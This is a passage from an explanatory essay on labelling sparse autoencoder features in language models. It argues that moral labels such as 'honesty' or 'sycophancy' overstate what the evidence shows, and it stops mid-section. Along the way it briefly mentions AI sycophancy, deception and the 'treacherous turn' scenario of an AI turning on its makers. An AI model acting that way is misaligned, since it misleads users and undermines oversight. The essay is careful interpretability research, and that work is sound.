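# Moral names for sparse autoencoder features and the risk of reading motives into them

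## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what its name can claim

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few active units drawn from a very large set. Researchers call the units features and the full set a dictionary. A new feature has only a number. People or other language models then look at the text that activates it and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "immunology". Some labels are moral words, including "honesty", "sycophantic praise", "empathy" and "guilt".

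Moral labels are ambiguous in a way that "Golden Gate Bridge" is not, because honesty can be either the subject of a text or a quality of the speaker. A language model processes text about honesty and also produces answers that are true or false. The label "honesty" alone does not show whether a feature tracks what a passage is about or helps determine whether the model's answers are true.

### Vectors, neurons and superposition

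A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vector depends on the preceding text as well as the token itself, so "bank" has a different vector after "river" than after "savings". Later layers use only these vectors as input, so any information the model has extracted about honesty in a passage must be encoded in them.

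The vector is hard to interpret one entry at a time. In some parts of a model, each entry is the output of a single neuron, the smallest computing unit, and most neurons do not stand for a single subject. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with 512 neurons in its one layer and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page). Knowing that this neuron is active therefore reveals very little about the text. Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it fires (becomes active) on several unrelated things.

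One proposed cause is superposition. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its vectors. If so, a space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at exact right angles to one another, but many more that are almost at right angles. A model that uses these almost-perpendicular directions can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as few of them occur together. Few do in ordinary text, where most passages don't involve Korean, HTTP or honesty. Each concept's direction then runs across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

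Superposition may not fully explain polysemantic neurons, because a neuron can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four kinds of text, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the error, so it favours the neuron that mixes A with B. Partly because of this result, the group moved from trying to build models with neurons that each have one meaning to decomposing ordinary models after training.

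### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector

Write x for the vector at one token and D for its length, and let F be the number of features in the dictionary, usually much larger than D. The sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each feature fires:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature number i, and eᵢ is that feature's encoder weights, a list of D numbers learned in training. The product eᵢ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x points the same way as eᵢ. The encoder bias aᵢ is another trained number that shifts the threshold at which the feature activates. ReLU turns negative results into zero, which leaves most features inactive on most tokens.

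The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from the activations:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, again D adjustable numbers, and b is a constant vector, the decoder bias. The result x̂ is the reconstruction of x. During training, a computer adjusts the weights, directions and biases to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

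L = average over all x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ( f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖ ) ]

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, and the term after it is the sparsity penalty, which grows as features fire more strongly. The researchers choose the positive number λ, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, which would not make anything sparser.

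*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Its three dictionaries held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activity. The dictionaries therefore missed up to 35 percent of the variance, which no feature label could describe.

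A tiny example shows the arithmetic. Let the vector have two entries and the dictionary three features, with these directions:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8)

Each direction has length 1, the encoder weights equal the directions, and all biases are zero. The first entry of the vector changes whenever any of the three features is active, so anyone who looked only at that entry would find it polysemantic.

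For x = (2, 0.5), the encoder gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 = 2 for feature 1, −0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.8 for feature 2, and −1.6 for feature 3. ReLU sets the two negative values to 0, so only feature 1 is active. The reconstruction is 2 × d₁ = (2, 0), which misses the second entry of x by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the loss is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

A different encoder could have reproduced x exactly with two features, activating feature 1 at 2.375 and feature 2 at 0.625. Its error would be zero and its penalty 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so at this setting the single feature has the lower total of error and penalty, despite its small error. With λ = 0.1, the pair has the lower total, at 0.30 compared with 0.45 for the single feature. Whether feature 2 counts as present in this piece of text therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of λ.

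Suppose feature 1 fires on passages about telling the truth, and someone labels it "honesty". The label is not part of the formulas, so removing it would change no activation. The sparse autoencoder was trained only on the vectors, without information about which passages concerned honesty or what the language model went on to do. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a feature's effects on the model's output remain available as an independent check. It also means that training does not guarantee that a feature has the effects its name suggests.

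Features are also not guaranteed to match human concepts one to one. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model really consists of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although finding similar features in separately trained models inclines them to think that features reflect something beyond a single model. Templeton and colleagues concede that their loss is only a stand-in for interpretability and that they have no "ground truth" to measure it against. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined sets of features that are active together. Texts with overlapping sets tended to be related in meaning, but the sets matched human category boundaries no better than the model's raw vectors did, and adding an adjective to a noun could deactivate many of the previously active features. A dictionary of features is therefore a poor glossary, because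 a feature may become inactive while the concept in its label is still in the text.

### Four claims in one label

A person who writes "honesty" beside a feature may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What the person means by "honesty" | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Wording claim | The feature fires on certain words, phrases or topics, such as "honest", "frankly" or "tell the truth". | The feature's strong activations fall mostly on passages without those words or topics. |
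| Concept claim | The feature represents honesty however a text words it. | The feature stays silent on honesty described in other words, or fires just as strongly where "honest" is only a figure of speech. |
| Behaviour claim | The feature helps to cause the model's own honest answers. | Forcing the feature up or down while the model answers leaves the truthfulness of its answers unchanged. |
| Motive claim | The model answers truthfully because of its honesty. | The truthful answers stop once some other reason for them, such as the user's approval, falls away. |

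The wording claim is easy to support. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) names features without any human or language model reading the passages. Its procedure ran about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text through GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and labeled each feature with the five different tokens on which it fired most strongly. Of 131,072 features, 99.0 percent received a label, and the rest never fired. A feature whose five tokens were all forms of "honest" would support the wording claim, at least for mathematical text, but no stronger claim. The high coverage is not evidence about what the features mean, since any feature that fires at all gets a label.

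Showing that a feature detects the concept of honesty, and not just the word "honest", requires examples in which only one of the two is present. "To be honest, the soup was cold" contains the word but has little to do with the virtue. "She told the buyer about the crack in the engine before he asked" describes honesty without naming it. If a feature's top-activating examples (the passages on which it fires most strongly) all contain the word "honest", a detector for the word and a detector for the concept could have produced the same list, and more examples of that kind won't show which one the feature is.

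Templeton and colleagues tested their Golden Gate Bridge feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, with the English removed, and it still fired strongly. This is good evidence that the feature responds to the landmark rather than to particular words. Translation is a weaker test for an honesty feature, because a translated sentence about honesty usually still contains a word for honesty. The test rules out a detector for the English word, but not a detector for honesty vocabulary in general.

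Even if the concept claim holds, it is still unclear whether the feature has anything to do with the model's own conduct. Distinguishing a truthful witness from a lying one helps a model predict the next line of a courtroom drama, whether or not the model's own answers are true. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about vice when they distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They trained their sparse autoencoders on text that contained no conversations in the format the model uses with its users. The examples in such text mainly show honesty or deceit among other people.

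The same feature might even be used in opposite ways. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a model could use features for emotions while telling a user that it has no emotions, or a feature for harmful AI while explaining that its training made it harmless. This is a possibility, not a finding, but it means that a feature being active during an answer is not enough to show that the answer has the quality the feature is named for. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, attribute this gap between name and output to how researchers produce labels in bulk. A language model writes each label from passages on which the feature is active, so the label is in principle independent of the feature's effect on the model's output. Evidence about that effect has to come from elsewhere, usually from steering, which means forcing a feature's activation up or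 down while the model runs.

Artificially increasing the activation of a feature for openness and honesty made Claude 3 Sonnet answer accurately on a prompt where it had falsely claimed to forget a word, but so did increasing the activation of a feature for inner conflict. An effect on truthfulness therefore does not establish that a feature represents honesty. Claims about how a feature affects behaviour and what concept it represents need separate evidence, because either can be true without the other.

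Inferring motive from behaviour is already difficult with people. A shopkeeper may give correct change out of honesty or because cheating loses customers, and on an ordinary day both kinds of shopkeeper act alike. Similarly, a feature that reliably raises the share of true answers might do so by making the model imitate the manner of a careful expert, or by making it favour the sort of answers that earned approval in training. Either mechanism would be a real cause of truthful answers, but neither would mean that the model gave them out of honesty. Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, under which part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. A feature could meet both conditions without making the claim about motive any better supported.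 What more a motive would require is both a philosophical and an experimental question.

Interpretive projection means accepting a stronger claim about a feature because of the word chosen for it, without evidence for that claim. It can happen even when the feature was labelled carefully. Suppose someone checks a few dozen passages that activate a feature, finds that they all discuss truth-telling, and labels it "honesty", which is a fair summary of what the passages have in common. A colleague later sees "honesty" near the top of the list of features active during one of the model's answers and concludes that the model was being honest. The colleague has turned a claim about the wording of passages into a claim about the model's conduct, although nobody ran a further test.

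Readers can project bad motives onto a model as easily as good ones. For example, a reader might take a feature labelled "deception" as proof that the model deceives. The model may in fact deceive, but the label alone doesn't justify believing so, and later evidence of deception wouldn't make the reader's original inference sound.

### McDermott's "wishful mnemonics"

AI researchers have faced this problem before. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) criticized his field's use of "wishful mnemonics", such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", to name parts of a program. Ireson-Paine, in a short appreciation of the paper also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that these names describe what the programmer would like the code to do, not what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott as saying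 that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, then seeing whether anyone could still believe that it implemented some part of understanding.

Mitchell finds that the habit persists outside program code. Researchers name tests after the abilities they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension", and newspapers then report that computers read better than people when a program has only scored well on one narrow test. She grants that experts often use such words as shorthand, but argues that the shorthand can still shape how the experts themselves think about their systems.

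Much of this applies directly to features. The name has no effect on how the system works, but it suggests everything the English word means when applied to people, including whatever nobody has tested. Templeton and colleagues describe their automatically written labels as a helpful kind of "variable name", which McDermott might have taken as a warning.

McDermott's programmer chose the name before the code had shown any sign of the ability, whereas a feature gets its label after a person or a model has examined the passages it fires on. That inspection is evidence, so a label that summarises it does not beg the question as a claim about wording. If the passages are varied enough, the inspection may also support a concept claim. But it does not test the behaviour claim or the motive claim, so a label used to make either one is still open to the charge of wishfulness. The difference in order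 is also less clear in practice, because researchers often look for a feature for lying or flattery with prompts written for the purpose, and so have a word in mind before they have a feature.

McDermott's remedy is also harder to apply to features, because nobody wrote them, whereas his programmer had written the loop and could read it line by line. A dictionary of several million features identified only by number would be nearly unusable, and Templeton and colleagues found that labels made all their methods of searching for features much more effective. A workable compromise is to keep the names but claim less for them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which uses a few labelled features to study how AI agents use software tools, presents its labels as short aids to the reader rather than definitive names for the model's circuits.

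Anyone can apply McDermott's test to a feature by replacing its name with its number. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the feature for openness and honesty is 1M/560566. The claim "the honesty feature makes the model honest" sounds almost true by definition. When it is rewritten as "feature 1M/560566 makes the model honest", it is easier to recognize as a hypothesis about cause and effect that needs an experiment.

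## Finding candidate features and writing their labels

A feature starts out with only a number, and researchers name it in four steps. They choose a collection of text, search the dictionary for features that might interest them, gather the passages on which each candidate fires most strongly, and then write a label or have a language model write it. Templeton and colleagues worked this way on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and their study is still a useful example because they printed many labels next to the passages they were based on. A moral word can enter at any step, sometimes long before anyone writes a label.

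### Choosing the text

The text that trains the sparse autoencoder influences which features exist, and the text that supplies the examples determines which passages a labeller sees. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text similar to part of Claude 3 Sonnet's training data and took their examples from two public collections, the Pile and Common Crawl. Neither the training text nor these collections include the "Human:" and "Assistant:" exchanges on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model, and the group warns that the examples may not clearly show what a feature focused on such exchanges does. Many of the printed passages read like film subtitles and many others are comments from internet forums, so someone who labels a moral feature from them learns how it responds to characters and commenters.

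Rare subjects may have no feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary needs roughly a billion working features before it is likely to have one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. A search for something as specific as "admitting one's own mistake to a user" may therefore return only a broader feature learned from other kinds of text, and the searcher may be tempted to give it the specific name anyway.

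### Searching for candidates

The simplest search uses a single prompt. A researcher writes a sentence about the concept, runs it through the model and lists the features that fire most strongly on a chosen token. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five features in Claude 3 Sonnet were:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
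4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
5. landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

Someone who looked only at this prompt could have labeled all five features "bridge". A prompt containing the word "honest" could produce a similar mixture of features, and the researcher who typed the word would already have a label in mind for whichever feature came first.

The features that fire most strongly on a prompt often concern punctuation or syntax, so Templeton and colleagues usually searched with a set of prompts about one concept. They kept the features that fired on every prompt in the set and, in many searches, discarded those that also fired on a second set of "negative" prompts. Sometimes they had a Claude model write the prompts, for instance by requesting examples of "AIs pretending to be good". The search then depends on how that model uses the words "pretending"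 and "good".

Negative prompts rule out only the alternative explanations that somebody thought to test. Suppose the positive prompts are confessions ("I broke the vase, and I should have told you") and the negative prompts are weather reports. A feature for honesty would pass the filter, but so would features for first-person speech, apologies and household accidents. A better negative prompt would be a lie by the same speaker about the same vase, because it shares almost everything with the confession except the honesty.

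Templeton and colleagues used a filter of this kind to find features that are active when a person asks the model about itself. They asked it several such questions and removed the features that also fired on a similarly worded question about the weather. The remaining features related to robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment and ghosts. The group warned that an active feature for dangerous AI does not imply that the model has malicious goals, nor does one for consciousness imply that the model is conscious. The design of the search supports that caution, because it removes features that respond to questions in general but keeps those that reflect what people have written about AI, including the plots of films.

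A third way to search is to start from a feature that already has a label and look at its neighbours. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two feature directions:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two features' directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Neighbours, which are features with high cosine similarity, tend to have related subjects. Templeton and colleagues found three regions around a feature for inner conflict (1M/284095). One is about balancing trade-offs, another close to it is about opposing principles and legal conflict, and a more distant one is about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt. A researcher looking for "guilt" could find candidates here without writing any prompts.

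Even so, a feature should not be given its neighbour's name. The neighbourhood of the immunology feature includes a group about legal and social immunity, which shares little with medicine beyond a word. A nearest neighbour may also be far away. In the three-feature dictionary from the previous section, the nearest neighbour of feature 2 is feature 3, although they point partly in opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.28).

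The fourth method, attribution, ranks features by their estimated effect on the model's next token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The researcher picks two tokens, A and B, and calculates how the lead of A over B would change with a small change in each entry of the vector x. The results form a list g, the gradient. The attribution of feature i is then

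fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · g)

In the earlier example, feature 1 had activation 2 and direction (1, 0). If g is (0.3, 1), feature 1's attribution is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so switching the feature off should reduce A's lead by about 0.6. This is approximate because the output of the model's later layers does not change in exact proportion to changes in x.

Attribution can find features that a ranking by activation would miss. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and compared the completions "sad" and "happy". The two features with the highest attributions were for needing to be alone and for sadness. When they ranked features by average activation instead, excluding those that fired on the start of the text, the feature for needing to be alone still came first, but the next two fired on "be" in phrases like "want to be" and on the word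 "alone".

When researchers use attribution to find features, their choice of tokens can introduce moral assumptions. In one example, a user asked how to make methamphetamine and the model's reply began with "I". The feature with the highest attribution for the next word, "cannot", fires on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Templeton and colleagues describe it as a general feature related to harm. Someone might be inclined to call it "conscience" because the search started from a refusal, but that name is further from the text that activates the feature. The attribution is evidence that the feature contributes to the refusal, but a detector for harmful subjects would contribute in the same way whatever the reason for refusing.

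### From passages to a label

Once researchers have a candidate feature, they run a large set of text through the model and sort the passages by how strongly the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues print a few of the top 20 passages for most of the features they discuss. They also sampled passages at random from bands between zero and the maximum activation, since weaker activations can look different. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A label based only on the top 20 describes only the passages where the feature fires most strongly.

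A person or an explainer model (a language model shown a feature's activations) then writes the label. The 2024 study gives short names in its main text and longer descriptions, most written by Claude and some by hand, in an appendix. Several features appear in both places, so readers can compare two labels with the passages.

| Feature | Name in the main text | Description in the appendix | What the printed passages contain |
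|---|---|---|---|
| 1M/847723 | Sycophantic praise | None | Characters flatter emperors, masters and other powerful listeners |
| 34M/19922975 | Empathy / "yeah me too" | Expressions of empathy or relating to someone else's experience | Speakers point out something they have in common with a listener |
| 34M/29589962 | Treacherous turns | People exposing their true goals after a triggering event | Companies and a prosecutor go back on their word once they have what they want |
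| 34M/25499719 | Developing biological weapons | Discussion of the threat of biological weapons | Explanations of why diseases might attract attackers |
| 1M/560566 | Openness and honesty | None | None printed |

The label "sycophantic praise" fits the feature's passages well. In one, a speaker toasts the "greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero", and in another, a servant tells his master, "Your wisdom is unquestionable." But "sycophantic" implies that the speakers praise to win favour, whereas the feature may respond only to extravagant compliments addressed to someone powerful. A sincere admirer could use the same words. "Extravagant praise of a listener" would describe the passages without assigning a motive to the speakers or the model.

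The empathy label goes further beyond its evidence. One character says "I'm an orphan too", another "I have braces, too", and a third "I am also a Jew." These speakers all claim to share a fact or experience with the person they are talking to, and some may also feel for that person. Another speaker says that he drinks too, but that he never learned how to kill someone, which shows little sympathy. The informal half of the label, "yeah me too", describes the passages better than "empathy" does, but the appendix keeps only "empathy".

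Headings can also imply a judgment about a feature. The main text groups the empathy feature with sycophancy, and the appendix lists it under "Deception and social manipulation". The same heading covers a feature that the appendix describes as firing on text that expresses "an opinion, argument or stance on a topic". A reader who remembers the heading but not the passages might think both features are about manipulating people.

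The two labels for 34M/29589962 also suggest different things. In writing about AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is the moment when an AI system that has behaved well turns against its makers because it has become strong enough to do so. The printed passages concern one company buying another, websites that add advertising once they dominate a market, and a prosecutor who ignores a promise after a confession. The longer description fits these passages, but the short name adds a scenario that appears in none of them. For 34M/25499719, the label in the main text names an activity, developing weapons, while the one in the appendix names a subject of discussion, and the passages support the appendix's label.

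The printed study does not allow this comparison for "openness and honesty" because it gives the label and a steering result but no passages. Feature numbers in the online version link to larger samples of activations, which anyone relying on this label should read first. Until then, even the claim about wording is uncertain, since the feature might fire on frank conversation, the vocabulary of transparency or people confessing secrets.

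Templeton and colleagues do not claim that their moral labels reveal the model's character. They expected to find such features because the training data must have contained many stories of betrayal and flattery. They add that a feature could in principle respond reliably to something yet have no function in the model.

### Why language models write most of the labels

There are too many features for people to label by hand. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, about 12 million of the 34 million features fired at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens. At one minute per feature, labelling those 12 million would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred years of full-time work, for just one dictionary from one layer of one model. Without automatic labels, researchers would look only at the few features that their own prompts turned up.

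When an explainer model labels a whole dictionary in advance, it works from passages and activations, without information about whether a researcher will later search for guilt or flattery. This also makes its labels more independent than those of a person who has just spent an afternoon searching for a guilt feature.

However, the labels are not very consistent. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, note that different language models often explain the same feature differently. They also object to giving each feature one label after one reading, because many features fire on several distinct patterns. In their method, a language model proposes four explanations from ten top-activating passages, then writes new text to test each one. The system runs this text through the model that contains the feature, measures the feature's activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation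 accordingly.

Han and colleagues compared the results with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and automatic descriptions of them. One feature in GPT-OSS-20B had a label about terrestrial contexts such as habitats, ecosystems and animals. In the tests, it fired strongly on the word "terrestrial" and on fragments of it, and weakly on "aquatic" when it was listed beside "terrestrial". A feature in Qwen3-4b, a small open model, had a label about English contractions with "n't". It responded to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't".

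In the first case, the explainer model had seen passages containing one word and described the subject of those passages. The same mistake with a moral word would label a detector for the word "honest" as an "honesty" feature. These cases show that a label can sound like a careful summary and still be wrong about the first new example. They do not show how often such mistakes happen, because Han and colleagues picked them to illustrate their method, from an experiment with only ten features per layer. None of the cases involves a moral feature.

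*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error. GPT-5 had labelled a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, as "third-person singular present-tense verbs". The feature did not activate on a sentence written to fit that label, in which an analyst "checks", "signs" and "sends". It fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label may well have been true of the passages GPT-5 saw, but it failed because those passages had something much narrower in common.

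He and colleagues try to prevent such errors by training an explainer model on the feature's actual activations. The explainer receives the feature's direction instead of a list of passages, and first learns to imitate existing Neuronpedia labels. It then writes several candidate labels for each new feature, a second model writes sample texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers measure how strongly those texts activate the feature. Further training teaches the explainer to prefer the label whose texts activate the feature most strongly over other plausible labels. For the "Hates" feature, an invented list of film titles produced an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia. "Top-activating examples" are therefore only the top examples in a particular collection, and a short invented text may activate the feature more strongly than any of them.

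The method also made labels more distinctive. He and colleagues took 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often features with very different directions received similar descriptions. The rate was 15.92 percent for Neuronpedia's default labels and 3.74 percent for the new explainer's. Broad moral words are prone to this problem. Of two features labeled "honesty", one might fire on court testimony and the other on product reviews, and a search for the word would return both without distinguishing them.

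### A study that rewrote its labels

Labels can also change when the text changes. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) searched for sycophancy in a dictionary of 65,536 features for Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike the 2024 dictionaries, this one was trained on conversations between people and chatbots.

The researchers started with questions from users who describe themselves and their opinions. The model wrote a neutral answer to each, then rewrote it three times to be more sycophantic, and separately three times to be less so. The result was a scale from −3 to +3. For each feature, the researchers calculated the mean activation at every level and kept those for which

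mean at 0 ≤ mean at +1 ≤ mean at +2 ≤ mean at +3

The researchers selected features for the opposite behaviour, which they call rejection, by reversing the same rule. Many of the selected features had labels that seemed unrelated to either behaviour, so the researchers ran automatic labelling again on their own graded answers, and people refined the new labels.

| Original label | Revised label | What the printed passages share |
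|---|---|---|
| Technical discussions of icons in programming contexts | Sycophantic elevation of individuals to revered, iconic, or legendary status | "icon" or a word containing it |
| Descriptions of victims trembling with fear in exploitative situations | Sycophantic trembling: expressing exaggerated awe, reverence, or subservience | "tremble" or "tremor" |
| Programming iteration concepts and syntax | Rejects repeated/rehashed user inputs | "iteration" |

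Bohacek and colleagues treat the revised labels as better aligned with behaviour, which is true on the graded answers. But the right-hand column suggests another explanation. The first feature may simply detect the word "icon". Programmers use that word for small pictures on a screen and flatterers use it for people they praise, so each label would fit one collection but describe the feature poorly. A feature that detects this word would also pass the selection rule if the more sycophantic answers use "icon" more often.

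Unlike the automatic labels, the revised labels are not independent of the experiment. When every passage in a collection comes from an experiment on sycophancy, any feature that fires on those passages can look like part of sycophancy. A feature that also fires on "Click the icon to save the file" would need a different name, but examining more flattering text would not reveal this.

The experiment also shows how much the result depends on the first moral word. Bohacek and colleagues describe sycophancy as tailoring an answer to the user's preferences at the expense of factual accuracy, but instructions to be more sycophantic mostly made the model more flattering. A second language model rated 175 of the answers for seven traits on a scale from 0 to 4. Overt flattery averaged 1.20 at the neutral level and reached the maximum of 4.00 after a single rewrite. Failure to correct a false assumption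 averaged no more than 0.32 at any level.

The selected features' combined activation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with overt flattery, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in order. The correlation was only 0.03 for both agreement with the user's beliefs and failure to correct, and neither result was statistically significant. Failure to correct varied so little that this data could hardly have revealed a connection, but agreement with the user's beliefs varied more. "Flattery features" is therefore a better-supported name than "sycophancy features", at least if sycophancy is taken to involve giving up the truth.

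### Choosing features by their labels

When a whole dictionary has labels, a researcher can search them for "sycophancy" or ask a language model which ones sound relevant to it. Both shortcuts select features by the text of their labels, so errors in the labels become errors in the selection.

Bohacek and colleagues print the original labels of fifteen features that they associate with sycophancy. None of the labels contains that word and only one mentions flattery, so a keyword search would have missed nearly all of them. A language model judging relevance might have accepted a few more, such as the label about submissive actions in roleplay, but would have had no reason to accept one about Spanish feminine articles or throat lozenges. The labels don't show whether those features deserved selection. Searching the revised labels would be a misleading check, because the researchers wrote "sycophantic"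 into them after choosing the features.

Small differences in a label's wording can decide whether a feature counts as representing a concept. When Templeton and colleagues checked whether their dictionaries had features for particular people and places, a person read automatic labels for the five most active features and judged whether each one singled out the concept. Under their rule, a label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman did not count, but one about such physicists and "especially" Feynman just did. An explainer model might write either phrase for the same feature. Moral concepts are harder to judge than a named person, because two careful people may disagree about whether "relating to someone else's experience" is empathy.

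A moral word may also retrieve the wrong kind of behaviour. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as sycophantic when it abandons its answer to a neutral question for one that a user or an authority suggests, whether or not it flatters anyone. When a user said "I think the answer might be" and named a wrong option, the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, answering without written reasoning, switched to that option on 38 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When models wrote out their reasoning, its length, grammar and emotional tone were almost the same with or without a suggestion in the prompt.

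A search for "sycophantic" would put a feature for compliments to emperors at the top because of its label, but that feature could stay inactive when the model switches its answers. To study this switching, a researcher would do better to collect pairs of prompts where the model switches on one but not the other, find the features that differ between them, and only then read the labels.

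## Scoring a label and what a high score leaves open

Researchers usually check a label by having another language model predict, from the label alone, when the feature fires. The test produces a single score. How strongly that score supports the label depends on which passages the test used, but a reader who sees "sycophancy, 0.90" may take it as strong evidence that the feature represents sycophancy.

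### Simulation scoring

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure. GPT-4 received a label and a passage, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

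r = Σ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σ (sₜ − s̄)² × Σ (aₜ − ā)² )

Here sₜ is the predicted activation at token t, aₜ is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Templeton and colleagues used a similar method on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet.

For example, a simulator given the label "honesty" and the sentence "To be honest, the soup was cold" scores a perfect 1 if it predicts activity only at "honest" and the feature fires only there.

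The score also depends heavily on the choice of passages. Researchers usually mix top-activating examples with random ones, because a rare feature hardly ever fires on random text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeated the scoring with random passages alone and got much lower scores, though the learned features still scored higher than the alternatives it tested.

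### Detection scoring

In detection scoring, a language model reads a feature's label and a set of passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues proposed this method partly because token-by-token simulation is expensive. By their estimate, scoring 100,000 features with an open Llama model costs about $588 by detection and $18,700 by simulation. They also argue that a label should separate passages that activate a feature from passages that don't, and that simulation scoring has largely ignored the second group.

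The tests used 100 activating and 100 silent passages per feature, with ten activating passages from each tenth of the feature's range of activation. With labels written from top-activating examples, the judge was good at ruling out silent passages but missed many of the weaker activations. In a related test called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with particular tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their passages, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Fuzzing and detection therefore match human ratings about as well as simulation does, and they cost less to run.

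Each passage was only 32 tokens long, and Paulo and colleagues expect their method to miss features that depend on longer text. Moral features may often depend on longer text, because a reader may need information from several pages earlier to recognise a statement as a lie.

Detection has since become common. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of it, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of passages that the judge classifies correctly. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a similar test to neurons, using ten passages that activate each neuron and ten that don't. Guessing would score 0.5. Neurons averaged 0.565 in an ordinary language model and 0.866 in a model designed to have few active neurons.

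An even split between active and silent passages is convenient but very unlike ordinary text. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical feature fires on less than 0.01 percent of relevant passages. Suppose a feature fires on exactly 0.01 percent, and the judge is right about 90 percent of the passages in each half of the test. In a million ordinary passages, the feature fires on 100, and the label fits 90 of them. The label also fits 10 percent of the 999,900 passages on which the feature is silent, or 99,990.

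In this example, the named concept is present 90 percent of the time when the feature fires (specificity), but the feature fires less than 0.1 percent of the time when the concept is present (sensitivity). If all the judge's mistakes were on the active half, the score would also be 0.90, but the consequences would be very different. Even a perfect record on 50 silent passages proves little, because a label that wrongly fits 1 percent of silent text still has a 61 percent chance of making no mistakes on them.

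### Two labels with the same score

The following passages and activations are invented for illustration. Two people have labelled the same feature, one as "sycophancy" and the other as "lavish compliments in dialogue".

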